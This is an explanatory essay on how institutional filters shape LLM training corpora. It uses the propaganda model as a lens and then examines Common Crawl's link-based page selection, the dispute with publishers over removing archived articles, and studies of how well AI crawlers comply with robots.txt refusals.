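# How institutions shape what language models are trained on

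## What is an institutional filter, and where does one act on training data?

A large language model is a program that produces text. It learns to do this from a training corpus, the collection of text that its developers assemble. Newspapers, ministries, shops, hobbyists and universities wrote nearly all of that text for human readers. Other organisations then copied, sold, withheld, sorted or discarded it, and only what was left went into a model.

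An institutional filter is a selection of text that results from an organisation's routine incentives or rules, whether or not anyone intends its effect on models. As Waight, Yang and colleagues write in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, training data "does not simply appear out of thin air". For example, a newspaper closes its archive to protect subscriptions, and a dataset builder drops pages that look like spam. Few of these organisations were thinking about language models. Several filters in a row can still produce an unplanned slant, which is a consistent tilt in the viewpoints, sources or groups that a corpus or a model favours.

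Media scholars faced a similar question long before language models existed: how can a press with many owners and no censor still lean consistently one way? The best-known structural answer is the propaganda model, which the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky published in 1988. Whether it also applies to training corpora depends on how they are assembled.

### From a news article to a corpus

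Developers count training text in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so "port" is probably one token, while a rare surname breaks into several. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through a huge corpus and learns to predict the next token. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) points out that much older "n-gram" models had the same goal and pursued it by counting which words followed which in a fixed window. Modern models do much more than count, but training still rewards them for matching the frequencies of the corpus, which is why its composition matters.

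Post-training comes later and uses far less text. Developers train the base model on example answers and on preferences between answers. This turns it into an assistant that has a particular tone, refuses some requests and tends to handle contested questions in particular ways.

Suppose a regional newspaper runs a 600-word report, roughly 800 tokens, on a strike at a local port. An editor has already made one selection by sending a reporter there. Next, a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and stores copies of them, has to find the page. The crawler may belong to an AI company or to Common Crawl, a US nonprofit whose free archive of web pages underlies many training corpora. No crawler reaches every page, so it may miss the report.

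The newspaper can also refuse crawlers in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website they may visit (compliance is voluntary), or sell its archive to a developer. Permission and crawling overlap in practice, because a compliant crawler reads robots.txt before it fetches any pages, and a purchased archive needs no crawler.

If a copy of the report gets this far, dataset builders process it along with billions of other pages. They strip out menus and advertisements, delete duplicates, and drop pages from sites on their blocklists. Often they also run a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble chosen examples of good text, and discard those with low scores. Finally, the developers set the mixture by dividing the remaining text into portions, such as news, books and computer code, and deciding how often to sample each during training. If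 they double the weight on news, the strike report appears in training about twice as often as it would if news were sampled in proportion to its size.

The strike report can also appear in a chatbot's answer through retrieval, which Lawfare distinguishes from training. In retrieval, the system looks up sources when it answers a question, so it can cite the report even if no training corpus contained it.

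### The five filters of the propaganda model

In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), Herman and Chomsky wanted to explain why American news media so often took the standpoint of government and large business when nobody forced them to. They described five filters that the raw material of news must pass through.

Ownership acts as a filter because starting a large publication is expensive. In 1837 a publisher could start a national weekly in Britain for under £1,000. By 1867 a new London daily needed about £50,000, and the *Sunday Express*, launched in 1918, spent over £2 million before it broke even. At those prices, the owners are rich people or large firms that share interests with other large firms. They can influence coverage by setting the company's general aims and picking its top managers, without editing stories themselves.

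Advertising acts as a subsidy that lets a newspaper sell below its production cost, and a rival without it loses readers until it closes. Advertisers pay for readers who have money to spend, so papers with poorer readers get less of the subsidy. The *Daily Herald*, a British paper with a mostly working-class readership, had 4.7 million readers in its last year, almost double those of *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* combined. It had 8.1 percent of national daily circulation but drew 3.5 percent of net advertising revenue, and it closed in the 1960s. Herman and Chomsky give cases of advertisers punishing outlets for their politics, but the subsidy would favor papers with wealthier readers even if no advertiser did this.

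The filter called sourcing arises because newsrooms need a steady, cheap supply of credible material, which large bureaucracies provide. The US Air Force disclosed that it had issued 45,000 headquarters and unit news releases, about 150 times the combined total from two church organisations that regularly challenged the Pentagon. Reporters can also presume that an official statement is accurate, whereas they have to spend money checking a dissident's claim.

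Flak is organised negative response, such as complaints, lawsuits and official threats, that can harm an outlet for carrying some content. An editor who expects it may drop a story before anyone complains. Anyone can write an angry letter, but flak that does serious harm takes resources. The annual income of Accuracy in Media, a monitoring group funded largely by corporations and wealthy heirs, grew from $5,000 in 1971 to $1.5 million in the early 1980s.

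The last filter is a dominant ideology, which in 1988 meant anticommunism. It divided the world into two camps and lowered the standard of evidence for accusations against the communist one. Herman later added faith in markets to this filter.

Herman and Chomsky show the filters working together in American coverage of two crackdowns on trade unions in the early 1980s. The crackdown in Poland became big news, but the one in Turkey did not. Poland had a communist government, so Washington supplied information freely and coverage sympathetic to the unionists drew no flak. Washington supported the Turkish government, so an American paper that took up the Turkish unionists' cause would have had to find its own sources and then face complaints.

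This can happen without anyone conspiring, which is central to Herman and Chomsky's argument. In their account, journalists can work with complete integrity because most of the selection has taken place around them, through which papers stayed solvent, which sources had press offices, and which stories were cheap to substantiate. In his 1996 Monthly Review essay *The Propaganda Model Revisited*, Herman described a decentralised market system and dismissed the question of intent as "an unmeasurable red herring".

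### Objections and replies

The early academic reception was cool, and critics called the model deterministic. Philip Schlesinger found the case studies telling but thought the book portrayed media that could hardly behave otherwise. Herman answered that every model has deterministic elements, and that critics should show where this one's predictions fail or offer a better model. Colin Sparks, a more sympathetic reader, proposed additions to Herman and Chomsky's model. *The Propaganda Model in the Early 21st Century* (Pedro, 2011) lists six factors that Sparks thought it needed to explain the real but limited variety of opinion in the press, including divisions within the capitalist class and the need to hold a mass audience that is often working class. Sparks also cited the Iraq war, over which leading British outlets split more sharply than the model would lead readers to expect. Herman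 and Chomsky had always allowed for open debate where elites disagree, so the British case does not refute them, but it does suggest that this exception is broad.

Other critics thought the model neglected what journalists themselves do. Daniel Hallin argued that professional norms had given reporters real independence. Herman replied that those norms include treating official sources as credible, which is what the sourcing filter describes. The reviewer Carlin Romano complained that Herman and Chomsky had not asked reporters why they wrote what they wrote. Herman (2003), in *The Propaganda Model*, responded that they had spoken with quite a few, and that reporters may be unaware of biases they have absorbed. This seems right, since counting stories can establish a pattern without interviews. But counting stories can't show how much worse the coverage would have been if reporters had not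 pushed back, and Sparks thought ordinary journalists sometimes do.

The hardest complaint to answer is about how the model is tested. Herman and Chomsky's main method was to pair similar events in which American interests lay on opposite sides, such as the murder of four American churchwomen by El Salvador's US-backed National Guard in 1980 and the murder of the priest Jerzy Popiełuszko by Poland's communist government in 1984. Pairing is a sensible design because it holds the type of event roughly fixed and varies its political usefulness, but it leaves the choice of pairs to the researcher. Allern (2022) reports in *Propagandamodellens renessanse* that Kurt and Gladys Lang accused Herman and Chomsky of choosing theirs "to make a political point". Oliver Boyd-Barrett added that the model offers no way to determine how much each filter matters in a given case.

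In a 2009 interview that Allern quotes, Herman and Chomsky limited the model's scope to the main thrust of coverage in many important cases, especially those with clear elite interests, united elite opinion and a disorganised opposition. This limit is reasonable, but it protects the model from counterexamples unless the researcher decides before looking at the coverage whether elites were united. Chomsky also predicted that scholars would dismiss the model if it was valid, but granted that they might dismiss it if it was invalid, so their neglect of it is not evidence either way. Sparks, writing in 2007, knew of no falsification of its main hypotheses. Allern still considers it a robust framework, chiefly for international news, but thinks it needs clarifying and in places revising.

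### From the newsroom to the corpus

Some of the five filters apply to corpus building better than others. Ownership has a fairly direct counterpart in the cost of training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues that the largest models require so much data and computation that private companies have a quasi-monopoly over them, and that the public has no say in the training data. The owner's influence is strongest at the mixture stage, where a few people set the weight of each data source.

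Sourcing in a newsroom resembles crawling and buying training data, because newsrooms and developers both want text in bulk, cheaply and without trouble, and they use more from whoever supplies it that way. CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* reports that established publishers are slowly litigating or negotiating licences one by one, while Russian and Chinese state outlets offer their English-language text free. Publishers defending their income and developers avoiding lawsuits could together tilt a corpus towards state media, though neither wants that.

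Flak acts on permission and on filtering, because a lawsuit or an official threat can make a category of text riskier to keep than to delete. The counterpart of the dominant ideology is vaguer. It could enter through a quality classifier, since somebody has to choose the examples of good text. It could also enter without any rule, if much of the available text reflects it. *The Homogenizing Effect* notes that training data often overrepresents dominant languages, cultures and ideologies.

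The analogy starts to fail with advertising, because a corpus has no advertisers of its own. Advertising money helped decide which web pages exist, so it has some indirect effect on a corpus through what people write, but no sponsor can withdraw from a corpus that gives offence. Space is also less scarce in a corpus. A front page has room for only a handful of stories, so each one chosen displaces another, whereas a corpus can usually include coverage of both the Polish and the Turkish crackdowns.

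A bigger difference from Herman and Chomsky's newsrooms is that developers can see a tilt in their training data and correct for it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers set out to remove Russian state propaganda. They excluded listed web domains in every language and also filtered Russian-language text by topic because, they argued, Russian law suppresses other views on certain subjects and leaves a one-sided record. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before when training a language model. Their procedure is also an institutional filter, though a deliberate one, and whether it removes a tilt or adds one depends on what the reader considers a neutral corpus.

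Post-training can also override what the corpus taught. In *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) reports that post-training a model for political alignment strongly changes its embedding space, the internal representation of how words and ideas relate, including how political concepts are positioned relative to each other. The slant of a corpus therefore can't be inferred directly from the slant of the finished assistant.

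Scholars have come close to applying the propaganda model to language models, but a full filter-by-filter application is hard to find. *Propaganda is All You Need* is about alignment, not the selection of text. *The Propaganda Model Today* (Pedro-Carañana, Broudy and Klaehn, 2018) collects extensions of the model, including a chapter by Christian Fuchs on the internet, big data and social media. In *The political economy of AI*, King, Abbas and Jegic (2026) use political economy, the tradition to which the propaganda model belongs, to analyse ChatGPT's outputs for anti-Palestinian media bias. The work of Waight and colleagues is perhaps the closest in structure. According to Princeton SPIA (2026), they use the term "institutional influence" for the effect of state media control on models through their training data.

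### How small preferences compound

Boyd-Barrett's complaint about unknown weights has a partial remedy in the case of corpora, because each stage passes or blocks a quantity of text that someone can in principle count. For a source $i$, say one newspaper, its share of the training text is

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{T_i\,c_i\,p_i\,f_i\,w_i}{\sum_j T_j\,c_j\,p_j\,f_j\,w_j}$$

where $T$ is the amount of text the source produces, $c$ the chance that a crawler collects it, $p$ the chance of permission or purchase, $f$ the chance of passing the filters and $w$ the mixture weight. Each chance applies to text that has survived the stages before it. The denominator adds up the same product for all sources, so it cancels when one compares two of them.

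This accounting is simplified. A purchased archive skips the crawler, so its $c$ is 1. Text that other sites repost has several chances to be included, and the copies should be counted in $T$.

Take two invented newspapers, A and B, with a modest advantage for A of 1.2 to 1 at every stage:

| After this stage | A, millions of tokens | B, millions of tokens | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text produced | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |
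| Crawled (60% against 50%) | 72 | 50 | 1.44 |
| Permitted or bought (90% against 75%) | 64.8 | 37.5 | 1.73 |
| Passed filters (48% against 40%) | 31.1 | 15 | 2.07 |
| Mixture weight (1.2 against 1) | 37.3 | 15 | 2.49 |

The resulting ratio is about 2.5 to 1, with A supplying 71 percent of the two papers' combined text and B 29 percent. Nobody saw a dramatic difference at any one step. For example, the team that ran the quality filter would have found pass rates of 48 and 40 percent and might well have thought them close enough.

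The example was set up so that every stage favours A. If a coin toss decided whether each stage favoured A or B, all five would favour the same side only one time in sixteen, and the most likely outcome (five times in eight) would be a net ratio of just 1.2 in one direction or the other. Small preferences therefore need a common cause to produce a large tilt. Herman and Chomsky believed that their filters reinforced one another because the same corporate community owns newspapers, advertises in them, supplies them with information and complains about their coverage. It is much less obvious that the filters on corpora reinforce one another. A wealthy publisher produces more text, but it also has more to lose by giving it away. If permission in the example ran 1.2 to 1 against A, the final ratio would drop to 1.73, and if A refused permission outright, it would drop to zero. Developers could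 also restore parity at the last stage by giving A a little under half of B's weight, provided they had measured the imbalance.

### The three links

A claim that some institution tilts a language model is really three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that a filter is uneven, meaning that it passes one kind of text at a higher rate than another. Comparing pass rates across groups can establish this. Unevenness is not necessarily a fault, since a spam filter is uneven on purpose, so the comparison needs a stated baseline, such as local newspapers against national ones or two dialects on the same subject.

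The next claim, that the filter changes the corpus, requires comparing the corpus's composition with and without the filter. The filter may have little or no effect because the text it blocks gets in through reposts, a later stage compensates, or the source is too small for its absence to change the corpus much.

The remaining claim is that the changed corpus changes the model. The propaganda model can't support this claim because, as Herman insisted, it describes how media behave and doesn't predict what audiences come to believe. He remarked that *Pravda* was a propaganda organ even though plenty of Soviet citizens disbelieved it. A language model is in the position of the audience, and it may learn the same facts and attitudes from other text in the corpus, or post-training may mask what it learned. Unlike media scholars, language model researchers can train two models on data that differs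 only in the disputed text and compare how they behave. This experiment is expensive at full scale, and much of the available evidence is a correlation between what a corpus contains and what a model produces.

The CyberScoop article reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, put questions about current international conflicts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that 57 percent of the responses cited what the think tank classed as state-aligned propaganda sources. This figure describes the models' answers, but it is easily mistaken for evidence about their training data. The citations may well come from retrieval when the question was asked, in which case the training corpus had little to do with them. To attribute the figure to training, someone would have to switch retrieval off and compare models trained with and without the outlets concerned.

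## How do crawlers choose which pages to collect?

Common Crawl's crawler is the best documented of those that supply training text, because Common Crawl publishes its code, map of links and monthly totals. At least 64 percent of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its archive, according to a Mozilla Foundation count that Common Crawl cites. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that more than 80 percent of the tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl.

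Gil Elbaz left Google in 2007 because he feared that its store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". That year he founded Common Crawl to give researchers and small firms the kind of crawl that only search companies had. AI training was not its original purpose. For some time, Common Crawl relied on lists of web addresses that other companies, including the search engine blekko, donated. As the donations dwindled, it began choosing addresses automatically, and since 2017 it has ranked websites almost entirely by their position in the web's network of links.

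### From 25 billion addresses to two billion pages

Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023. They described a process that starts with CrawlDB, an internal list of web addresses that held 25 billion entries in August 2023. Each entry includes a score based on links and records when the crawler last tried to visit the page. The list grows every month as the main crawl finds new links, smaller crawls search for more, and the software reads sitemaps, which are lists that some websites publish of their own pages.

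To choose a month's pages, the software calculates a score for each domain, such as wikipedia.org, and gives that score to every page on the domain. It then raises the scores of pages it has never visited or has not visited for a while, lowers those of pages it fetched recently, and takes the highest-scoring addresses until it has filled a quota. There is no fixed cutoff score, so a page can be collected one month and left out the next because other pages have moved above it. Common Crawl also fetches more pages from domains with higher scores, but it takes only a sample even of Wikipedia, partly to stay within the US doctrine of fair use.

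The quota in 2023 was about three billion pages. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. This is a judgement about quality, which Common Crawl usually avoids making. It keeps hate speech, for example, because somebody may want to study it, and leaves filtering to whoever downloads the archive. The main exception is spam. Networks of junk sites can trap a crawler in their links to one another, so the engineers watch for them and intervene manually.

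Recent crawls have contained fewer than three billion pages. The figures below come from *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) and Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

| Crawl | Pages | Registered domains | Pages never fetched before |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.29 billion | 36.8 million | 636 million (28%) |
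| October 2026 | 2.16 billion | 34.3 million | 830 million (38%) |
| November 2026 | 2.20 billion | 34.2 million | 768 million (35%) |

About two thirds of the November 2026 pages were therefore repeats, compared with the engineer's 2023 estimate of around half. A single month's total also understates how much of a website the archive holds. In July 2026 Common Crawl explained that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, which frees capacity for new ones.

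Nobody can say what share of the web this is. When Allison (2025) asked Common Crawl's mailing list in *CC as % of the web?*, Henry Thompson replied "0%, to quite a few decimal places", since websites now generate pages on request and the number of pages has no limit. It is possible to compare numbers of domains instead. Common Crawl's map of links from its June to August 2026 crawls contains 119.7 million domains. The November crawl captured pages from 34.2 million, equal to a little under 30 percent of that number.

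Some domains appear in every crawl. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work at Common Crawl, modelled its crawls as repeated draws from an urn whose contents slowly change. They estimated the chance of a domain being drawn in two ways, from how much pairs of crawls overlap and from how fast the count of distinct domains grows over successive crawls. The estimates would agree if every domain had the same chance, but they differed on 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025. They came much closer once the model included a permanent core that every crawl captures, making up about 40 percent of the domains in the urn. The urn holds only domains within the crawler's reach, so this is not 40 percent of the web. The remaining mismatch suggests that domains outside the core differ a lot from one another. Paris and colleagues note that no later filter can recover a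 page that the crawler never fetched.

### Harmonic centrality

The link-based score is called harmonic centrality. For a domain $v$ it is

$$H(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{d(u,v)}$$

where $d(u,v)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from domain $u$ to $v$. A domain that links directly to $v$ adds 1, a domain two steps away adds ½, and one with no path to $v$ adds nothing.

Suppose three domains link directly to a port authority's website and four more are two steps away. The website's score is $3 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 5$. A dockworkers' site with one domain linking directly and two more two steps away scores $1 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$. The port authority's pages therefore rank higher, regardless of what either site has written about a strike at the port.

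On the real web, the number of direct links to a site matters less than this small example suggests. To score highly, a site needs a short path from the well-connected part of the web, which a single link can provide. If 100 million domains can each reach a hub in three steps, the hub scores about 33 million. A small site with one link from that hub is at most four steps from all of those domains, so it scores at least 25 million. By contrast, 200 sites that all link to one another but have no links from outside score 199 each, however much they publish.

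This also explains why the measure resists spam. Google's PageRank, the better-known alternative, gives a domain a share of the score of each domain that links to it, so a ring of spam sites can inflate one another's scores. Under harmonic centrality, a thousand fake domains add at most a thousand points to a score that may run to tens of millions. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* lists this as an advantage over PageRank, and the engineer told Baack the same. However, harmonic centrality counts only distances, so it treats a real community whose sites mostly link to one another much like a link farm.

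### What the crawl misses

Baack concludes that automated selection makes text from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. This follows fairly directly from the formula if those communities receive few links from outside, but Baack did not test it by comparing pass rates for particular communities. A group with one well-linked forum or news site might have more of its pages collected than expected. The comparison looks feasible, since Common Crawl publishes both the scores and an index of what it fetched.

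Most of Common Crawl's archive is in English, partly because its servers are in the United States and websites that offer several languages tend to send them the English version by default. A Portuguese company's site could have a high score, get a visit every month and still contribute mainly English text. The size of this effect is unknown, because English would take up a large share of any crawl. To reduce the imbalance, Common Crawl began asking speakers of other languages to submit web addresses in December 2024.

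Other gaps are also unrelated to links. The crawler mainly collects HTML pages and rarely PDFs, so it probably misses many official reports and academic papers. Large social platforms such as Facebook have long blocked it, and a growing number of news publishers now do the same, so a domain can rank near the top and still supply almost no pages.

### Do links pick out good training text?

These gaps may matter to developers because well-linked pages mostly aren't the ones worth learning from, according to *CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025). For a sample of pages, Yu, Liu and Xiong compared the number of links pointing to each page with its score from a quality classifier that dataset builders already use, and found that the two correlated poorly.

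Yu and colleagues simulated crawlers on a stored copy of 900 million English web pages. Each crawler started from the same 10,000 random addresses and collected 20 million pages. They then trained a small model on each collection and ran it on 23 standard tests. On a scale where 0 is random guessing, the model trained on the most-linked pages scored 0.156, and the model trained on randomly chosen pages scored 0.175. The model trained on pages from CRAW4LLM, which follows links from the pages that a quality classifier rates highest, scored 0.213. That is close to the 0.224 achieved by classifying the whole collection and sampling from the best tenth. Yu and colleagues estimate that CRAW4LLM needs 21 percent as many pages as the link-based crawler for the same performance. The figure rises to 48 percent when it includes all the pages CRAW4LLM has to fetch in order to score them.

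The experiment is weaker evidence against Common Crawl's rule than it first appears. The simulated crawler counted direct links, whereas harmonic centrality can rank a site highly because of a single link, as the hub example shows. The simulation also left out Common Crawl's adjustment for recency. The result still counts against the rule, because both measures favour well-linked pages and counting links did worse than choosing pages at random. The proposed remedy, steering the crawler with a quality classifier, has a drawback that benchmark scores don't measure. Pages the classifier scored poorly would never reach the archive, so developers who disliked its choices could not go back and apply a different classifier to those pages, as they can now.

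Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, asked what central and peripheral sites each contribute. Their method, WebGraphMix, works on pages that Common Crawl has already collected. They scored 13.9 million hosts (a host is a single site address, such as en.wikipedia.org) mainly by betweenness, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest paths between other hosts. Then they trained models with 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 28 billion tokens each, varying only the choice of pages. These are the average scores on 23 tests:

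| How the pages were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.8% |
| Highest on a PageRank-like measure | 39.6% |
| Half central, half peripheral | 41.4% |
| Highest quality-classifier score | 42.3% |
| Half central, half peripheral, combined with quality score | 43.8% |

Peripheral hosts helped most with factual knowledge, raising accuracy from 34.2 to 35.4 percent, while the most central hosts by betweenness lowered it slightly. On a second measure of centrality, training only on central hosts cut reading comprehension by 2.4 points. Symbolic reasoning improved with either kind of host. Most of these differences are around a point, and the gain from mixing almost vanished (0.1 points) in models a third of the size, so the specific results may not replicate. The broad result still seems plausible, because small sites contain facts that the hubs don't repeat, and a crawler that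 ranks by links will tend to undersample those sites.

Badoni and colleagues also could not test the value of peripheral sites that Common Crawl never fetched. Their experiments and those of Yu and colleagues show that choosing pages by links changes what a model can do, which gives some support to the claim that the corpus shapes the model. But neither team measured viewpoints, so it is still unknown whether choosing pages this way changes what a model says about, for example, a strike.

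### Who runs the crawlers

Elbaz still chairs Common Crawl's board, and his family foundation is its main funder. The organisation had one employee around 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, and now has about 18. AI companies have begun to contribute. OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

How much this money matters is disputed. PPC Land (2026) reports that the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers, examined Common Crawl's tax filings and found that over 60 percent of donated funds in 2024 came from donors with close ties to AI companies or data brokers. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, describes AI companies' donations as a small fraction of operating needs. The first figure is a share of donations and the second a share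 of costs, so both could be right, but probably only if the Alliance's total leaves out most of the Elbaz money.

Common Crawl adopted the ranking rule six years before OpenAI and Anthropic donated in 2023, so their donations can't explain it. Skrenta says that no donor has any control over what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes. Elbaz's influence is easier to trace. He set the general aim of an open, uncurated resource, and the engineers' choices follow from it, much as Herman and Chomsky described the influence of newspaper owners.

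Far less is known about the leading laboratories' own crawlers. Baack lists Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI as companies that have them. Anthropic also crawls the web. According to figures PPC Land cites for July 2025, it fetched 38,000 pages for every visit it sent back to a publisher, compared with 1,091 for OpenAI. Those ratios give some indication of who benefits from the traffic, but they don't show how either company ranks pages. The companies could be using link scores, quality classifiers or lists of favoured sites. Baack notes that OpenAI and Meta, citing competition, disclosed nothing about the pretraining data for GPT-4 and Llama 2 respectively.

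A laboratory with its own crawler can also get pages from other suppliers. In October 2026 the music publisher Reservoir sued Anthropic over the lyrics to 853 songs, alleging that Claude was trained on them through Common Crawl and two other collections, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026). The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave, a browser and search company, of selling scraped news to leading AI developers as training data, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. If these allegations are right, a laboratory's corpus depends on several organisations' crawling rules as well as its own.

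### The dispute over removal

A publisher can block Common Crawl's future visits, but getting older copies removed is harder. The New York Times asked for removal in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers in Denmark, made the same request a year later. In December 2024, Common Crawl's attorney told the Danish group that about half of its content had been removed.

In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that articles from both were still in the archive, and that the archive's content files showed no modifications since 2016. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes his statement that Common Crawl had "opened a back door" to paywalled articles and appeared to be lying to publishers. The back door exists because some news sites run code in the reader's browser to check for a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so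 it can save the full article.

Skrenta denied the charges the same day, writing that the crawler does not log in to websites or use any method to evade restrictions. This is compatible with Reisner's description, since a program that ignores the subscription check has not logged in to anything. The disagreement is mostly over whether that counts as going behind a paywall. Common Crawl stores its captures in WARC files, an archiving format, and Skrenta concedes that it cannot edit these after publication without breaking their integrity. After a deletion request, it leaves the pages out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools and indexes. But each release comes with a list of every file, so a developer who downloads the files in bulk can presumably still get the text. It is hard to see how half of the Danish material could have been removed from files that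 nobody can edit, unless "removed" meant removed from the index.

The publishers' demands grew in 2026. In April the News/Media Alliance wrote that some members had waited more than two and a half years for Common Crawl to remove their content. It asked Common Crawl to delete content promptly on request, state publicly that it cannot authorise anyone to use that content, prohibit AI uses in its terms, and attach a warning to its registry of publishers that have opted out. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a cease-and-desist letter that a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent in June. Digital Content Next called on Common Crawl to stop scraping, keeping or sharing its members' protected content. It argued that copyright law "is not an opt-out regime", and its lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's assurances about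 removal amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

As a result, a training corpus can include a publisher's older work but lack its recent work. If a newspaper began refusing the crawler in 2023, its earlier reporting is still in the older files, which anyone can download, but developers have to get its later reporting some other way. A model trained on the whole archive could learn a good deal about 2016 from that paper but almost nothing about 2026.

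In October 2026, Project Timestamper announced in *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* that it had recorded cryptographic fingerprints of all 339 billion captures in Common Crawl's archive on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Common Crawl could still rewrite its files to remove an article, but anyone could now detect the change. Copies stored elsewhere are a bigger obstacle for the publishers. Parts of the archive have also been on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, since April 2026, and deleting the originals would not change the corpora that developers have already built from them.

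## Which websites refuse AI crawlers?

Website owners usually refuse crawlers in robots.txt, which sits at a fixed address on the site where anyone can read it. The regional newspaper that covered the port strike might publish this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

"User-agent" introduces the name of a crawler. GPTBot collects training text for OpenAI, and CCBot belongs to Common Crawl. The slash after "Disallow" covers every address on the site, so neither crawler should fetch any pages. The star stands for all crawlers the file doesn't name, such as Google's. These may fetch the strike report but should stay out of the subscribers' folder. If the newspaper had no robots.txt, every crawler could fetch any page under the standard.

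The robots.txt format dates from 1994, when website owners wanted to keep out badly behaved crawlers, and it has only a few commands. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor, points out that a site can't use robots.txt to permit indexing but forbid training, or to state a price. The site also can't use it to check that a program calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot.

Some AI companies partly make up for this by running separate crawlers for separate purposes. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes crawlers that collect training data from those that build a search index and those that fetch a page when a user asks a question. OpenAI has one of each, called GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. The newspaper refuses only GPTBot, so ChatGPT could still fetch the strike report to answer a question about the port. Pages fetched this way may still end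 up in training data if the company trains on its users' conversations. Google uses a single crawler for several purposes, but a site can opt out of AI training by refusing "Google-Extended", a name that exists only for this purpose and that no crawler uses.

Website owners therefore have to know a growing list of crawler names, and they make mistakes. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5 percent of websites refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but did not refuse ClaudeBot, the crawler that Anthropic documents.

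### Which crawlers comply?

Since compliance is voluntary, researchers have set up websites to test it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, posted four versions of robots.txt on one of Duke University's websites, each for two weeks. The original version closed only a few addresses. The others asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, to keep to one folder, or to stay away entirely. These are the shares of each crawler's activity that followed the rules:

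| Crawler | 30-second wait | One folder only | Whole site refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, user requests) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, AI search) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple, AI search) | 84% | 44% | 4% |

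Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter. Average compliance over all types of crawler fell from 62 percent for the rule to wait between requests to 26 percent for the total refusal, but GPTBot and ClaudeBot did not follow this pattern. Under the total refusal, both fetched only robots.txt, which is all that rule allows. This is odd for GPTBot, which had mostly ignored the less strict one-folder rule. Some crawlers may have been using old copies of the file, since each version was up for only two weeks and fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week.

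Liu and colleagues got a similar result for training crawlers. From September 2024 to March 2025, they ran two websites whose robots.txt files refused AI crawlers. Nine AI crawlers visited and seven complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider fetched robots.txt but ignored it. Applebot also complied, despite its 4 percent compliance rate at Duke. Impostors might explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues traced some violations to programs using another crawler's name.

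Crawlers that fetch pages for users obey robots.txt less reliably. ChatGPT's own fetcher and Meta's complied when Liu and colleagues triggered them, but of 23 third-party crawlers behind apps in ChatGPT's store, only one fetched the file and obeyed it, and twenty never requested it. According to *terms.txt*, in August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic, documented Perplexity using undeclared crawlers on sites that had refused its declared one. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites a study by Cui and colleagues that found further cases of language-model crawlers not following publishers' rules.

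A refusal therefore probably keeps new text away from the best-known training crawlers, but not out of chatbots' answers. PPC Land reports that a March 2026 BuzzStream study found that AI systems still cited 70.6 percent of the leading news sites that refused ChatGPT's live fetcher.

### The rise in refusals after 2023

Few websites had any reason to name an AI crawler in robots.txt before August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would respect the file. Longpre and colleagues used the Internet Archive's old copies of websites to audit 14,000 domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three corpora built from Common Crawl. In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in these corpora came from domains that completely refused at least one AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7 percent.

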